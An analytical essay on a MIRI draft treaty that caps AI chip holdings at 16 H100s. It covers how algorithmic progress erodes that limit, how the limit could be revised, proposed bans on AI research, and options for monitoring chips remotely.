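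The table gives the number of years before a two-year training run on 16 H100s could produce a model as capable as a present-day one.

| Computation the model takes today | 2.1-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's training ban) | Already possible | Already possible | Already possible |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^26 FLOP (above most Claude models of 2026) | 6.2 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
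| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest runs of 2025) | 8.4 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |

The same figures can be used to estimate how long a fixed limit of 16 chips would stay safe, given how much computation a dangerous model would take today. The argument for a shrinking limit assumes that the limit starts at the edge of what is safe. If a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP with present methods, however, a limit based on 10^24 FLOP starts with a hundredfold margin, and it could stay at 16 chips for about four years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Developers have released models trained with nearly 10^26 FLOP without a catastrophe, so there is probably some margin, but nobody knows how large it is.

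Four years is short for a halt that MIRI thinks may have to last decades. For a hundredfold margin to last 20 years, methods could improve by no more than this each year:

100^(1/20) ≈ 1.26-fold

Every central estimate of past progress is well above that. The rough calculation for a halt, with a thousandth of the computation available for experiments, gave 1.2- to 1.3-fold progress, so it is unclear whether a fixed limit of 16 chips would last even then.

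## Revising the limit and restricting research

If a fixed limit of 16 chips will not last, negotiators can lower it as methods improve or try to prevent those improvements. They might also let small owners keep their chips where they are, under remote monitoring.

### How MIRI's draft would change the number

The technical body in MIRI's draft could change the size limit without a formal amendment. Ordinarily, its director-general proposes a new limit, which stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. If delay would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the limit, the training thresholds and the boundaries of forbidden research. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

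An emergency change is therefore harder to keep than an ordinary one, which stays in force if the council does nothing. The text leaves open whether one government could veto an emergency change before the 30 days are up, and whether the director-general could reissue a lapsed change.

Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a strength, because neither government can relax the rules alone under short-term pressure. But the requirement also lets either government block a lower limit. The council would hold a review conference every three years, which is too rarely to help much. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the safe size would shrink 27-fold between conferences. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

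Miotti's 2023 treaty would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its two training thresholds. Miotti expects these to fall over time because of better algorithms and discoveries such as new prompting techniques. An international agency, set up later, would take over adjusting them. Lowering the thresholds could widen the duty to report hardware, because that duty depends on the lower one.

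Neither draft includes a schedule for lowering its limits. If the size limit fell by a set fraction each year unless both governments agreed to hold it, a deadlock would no longer block reductions, which would ease the veto problem. But owners would lose chips unnecessarily if progress were slower than the schedule assumed.

### What tests of monitored models can show

Under Article XIII, the technical body could test any model from declared training, including runs in the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Its own staff would run the tests, and governments might receive a summary. The results would help the body decide whether to change the size limit. Suppose a new model trained with 10^23 FLOP performed as well as one that needed 2 × 10^23 FLOP when the agreement began. Training methods would have become twice as efficient, and the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to eight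 to keep the same margin.

The tests would probably miss the most worrying progress. Monitored runs may use only approved methods, which MIRI expects to be those that existed before the agreement, so the tests would mostly measure what old methods can do. An application that included an unlisted method would reveal illegal research, but a developer with a secret method has no reason to apply.

MIRI wrote in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, but that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed progress.

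### From 16 chips to eight

MIRI had considered Scher and colleagues' fallback of eight H100-equivalents before it settled on 16. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk published in August, described a draft treaty that set the limit at about eight.

Halving the limit makes up for one doubling in the efficiency of training methods. The time this takes is:

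years = ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly gain)

If methods become three times as efficient each year, their efficiency doubles in about 7.6 months. The technical body would then have to halve the limit again.

Each cut to the limit also brings in more owners. If cluster sizes follow the Pareto distribution that Scher and colleagues assume, halving the limit multiplies the number of covered clusters by 2^*a*, where *a* is the distribution's shape parameter. The number rises by 41 percent if *a* is 0.5 and doubles if *a* is 1.

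### An owner with 12 chips

Suppose an engineering firm owns 12 H100s, which cost about $375,000 in 2025, and the director-general uses the emergency power to lower the limit to eight.

The firm gets no notice period. Article V's 120 days run from the date the agreement takes effect, and nothing in the text starts a new period when the limit changes. The 12 chips become a covered cluster at once, and the firm's government is in breach until the chips are in a declared facility. The government's next update of the chip register might be up to 90 days away, but that deadline doesn't give the firm more time to move the chips.

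The firm could not comply quickly. It cannot sell four chips to get back under the limit, because Article V forbids reassigning chips in order to exempt a cluster from the rules. Moving all 12 chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. If the chips moved on day 15 and the change lapsed on day 30, the firm would be exempt again, but its chips would be in someone else's facility. Bringing them back would take another 14 days' notice and another approval.

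An emergency cut in the size limit would therefore do little within 30 days except prompt some owners to come forward. An emergency cut in the training thresholds would work better, because inspectors could apply the lower thresholds to monitored runs the same day.

The articles give the firm no right to compensation either. In the United States, the firm could argue that the government had taken its property and owed it payment under the Fifth Amendment. That argument is weaker if the firm still owns the chips and can use them remotely.

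Negotiators could add a notice period at little risk. If methods had become twice as efficient, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 5 × 10^23, and the firm would need:

(5 × 10^23) ÷ (12 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2 × 10^7 seconds, or 16 months

With eight chips, the firm would need two years, the margin MIRI's limit originally gave. The agreement could require the firm to declare its chips within a few days and give it 120 days to move them. The firm could not finish such a run in that time unless it had started many months earlier.

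### What Article VIII would forbid

Repeated cuts would burden more owners each time and eventually reach ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the progress that makes cuts necessary. Article VIII would restrict four kinds of research, all of which could weaken the size limit:

- Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would make models much more capable or greatly reduce the computation needed. An exempt owner could use them to train a stronger model on the same chips.
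- Methods for training across many sites, which could let people combine exempt holdings.
- New ways to manufacture AI chips, which could create a supply that inspectors do not track.
- Faster or more efficient chip designs, which would make a hidden data centre easier to conceal.

The technical body would class each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They would have to prevent anyone from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. The technical body could extend the rules to other approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

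Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think it is necessary because AI improves through both more computation and better algorithms, so progress would continue if an agreement limited only one of them. They also expect that much better algorithms are possible, since current models need far more data to learn than people do.

If research restrictions and the shortage of computing power slowed progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the limit would first have to fall to eight after almost four years instead of eight months.

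### How governments would check

Each country would have an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and receive reports from anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, with the researchers' own government observing, and could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

These checks are practical only if fairly few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the publications for six leading models. From this they estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Officials could follow the careers of 5,000 people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the millions who have at least basic technical knowledge of AI are too many to follow.

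An agreement could include support for researchers as well as penalties. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work. AI researchers who lost their jobs under an agreement might need similar help.

### Objections to the research ban

A ban on publishing research would face a free-speech challenge in the United States. Scher acknowledges this and cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the case ended before a higher court could rule. *Bernstein v. United States*, a challenge to controls on encryption research, reached an appeals court but also left no strongly binding precedent. Scher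 concludes that it is still unclear whether the Constitution would allow such a ban.

These examples show that governments can restrict research, but they do little to show that restricting AI research would be acceptable. Nuclear weapon designs have few civilian uses, whereas a cheaper way to train AI could help a hospital as much as a secret project. The director-general could also change the boundaries of forbidden research with immediate effect, making a laboratory's lawful project illegal. A right of appeal and a narrow definition of banned research would reduce this risk.

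Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Scher calls checking compliance with the ban "one of our big question marks". Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but concede that an alternative to deep learning might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. They argue that a ban would still slow progress even if some people broke it, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This is plausible because modern AI research has relied heavily on open publication and large budgets.

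The reply is weaker if AI systems do the research. Scher warned in 2025 that inspectors would then have to determine whether anyone was using models for AI development, which is much harder than tracking people. AI systems already do some of this work at Anthropic. The exemption for small holdings adds to the difficulty because owners of exempt chips can run downloaded models without anyone checking what the models do.

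A ban also cannot recall ideas that researchers have already published. MIRI replies that it does not need to, because the limit on training already accounts for methods from before the agreement, so the research ban only has to stop new methods from accumulating. This answer is reasonable for methods whose value people already understand, but less convincing for published ideas that nobody has yet tried at scale or combined with others.

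### Monitoring chips where they are

Scher and colleagues want covered chips kept in declared facilities because current chips aren't secure enough to be monitored reliably from a distance. If chips had secure built-in monitoring, the firm with 12 chips could keep them in its office while inspectors checked their use remotely.

Their timetable comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that the best mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. These would have to resist a capable government that faced serious consequences if others caught it tampering. Less secure versions might take only months. Putting the best mechanisms into use would take longer:

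- New chips might take another four years to produce, for a total of six to nine years.
- Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years, for a total of three to seven.

The retrofitting estimate depends on authorities already tracking the chips, but they would not be tracking most exempt ones. An owner could also refuse to install the new software. Remote monitoring would reveal small holdings only after someone had found them or their owners had come forward.

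Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on these mechanisms in 2025. Several projects in 2026 worked on equipment for data centres instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The devices record a digital fingerprint of everything that passes, so an auditor can later demand the original data and check that it matches the fingerprint. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that combines such devices with rerunning declared jobs on computers that each side trusts, and is meant for quick installation in existing data centres.

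This could make monitoring at declared sites much better without waiting for new chips, but it would not find undeclared ones. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum draft describing a similar system, objected that a government could still build data centres that inspectors didn't know about. The author agreed that this was a very important problem but treated it as out of scope. The equipment would also be far more practical to install and protect at one large data centre than at thousands of offices with a dozen chips each.

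Some recent chips have trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas that can hide data even from the machine's operator and prove which software is running. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), Gloria Z thinks they could support monitoring but is unsure whether their security assumptions are acceptable. Trail of Bits audited a WhatsApp feature that relies on TEEs and found several vulnerabilities, which Meta then fixed (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

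Imperfect security in built-in monitoring matters less for small private owners than for governments. A university is unlikely to break into its own chips, and Scher and colleagues expect tracking software to work best against people without a state's resources. Built-in monitoring could therefore be good enough for a firm with 12 chips long before it was suitable for a military data centre.

Owners might still object. A reader of Gloria Z's essay opposed any use of trusted execution environments, arguing that companies had spent decades using them to restrict their customers' freedom. MIRI's draft also allows for mechanisms that would let the executive council switch chips off remotely. If negotiators extended these mechanisms to small holdings, owners could keep their chips at home but would lose much of the independence that the exemption protects.

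### Where lowering the limit has to stop

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. In their timetable for registering clusters, the entry for a single H100 is "Never." Halving the 16-chip limit four times would reduce it to one H100. One or two further cuts would extend it to single gaming PCs, and authorities would have to monitor people's homes.

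Scher and colleagues propose no size limit that would still work if dangerous training became possible on a home computer. They rely on the research restrictions to prevent this, and suggest that the restrictions might have to cover research into consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently.
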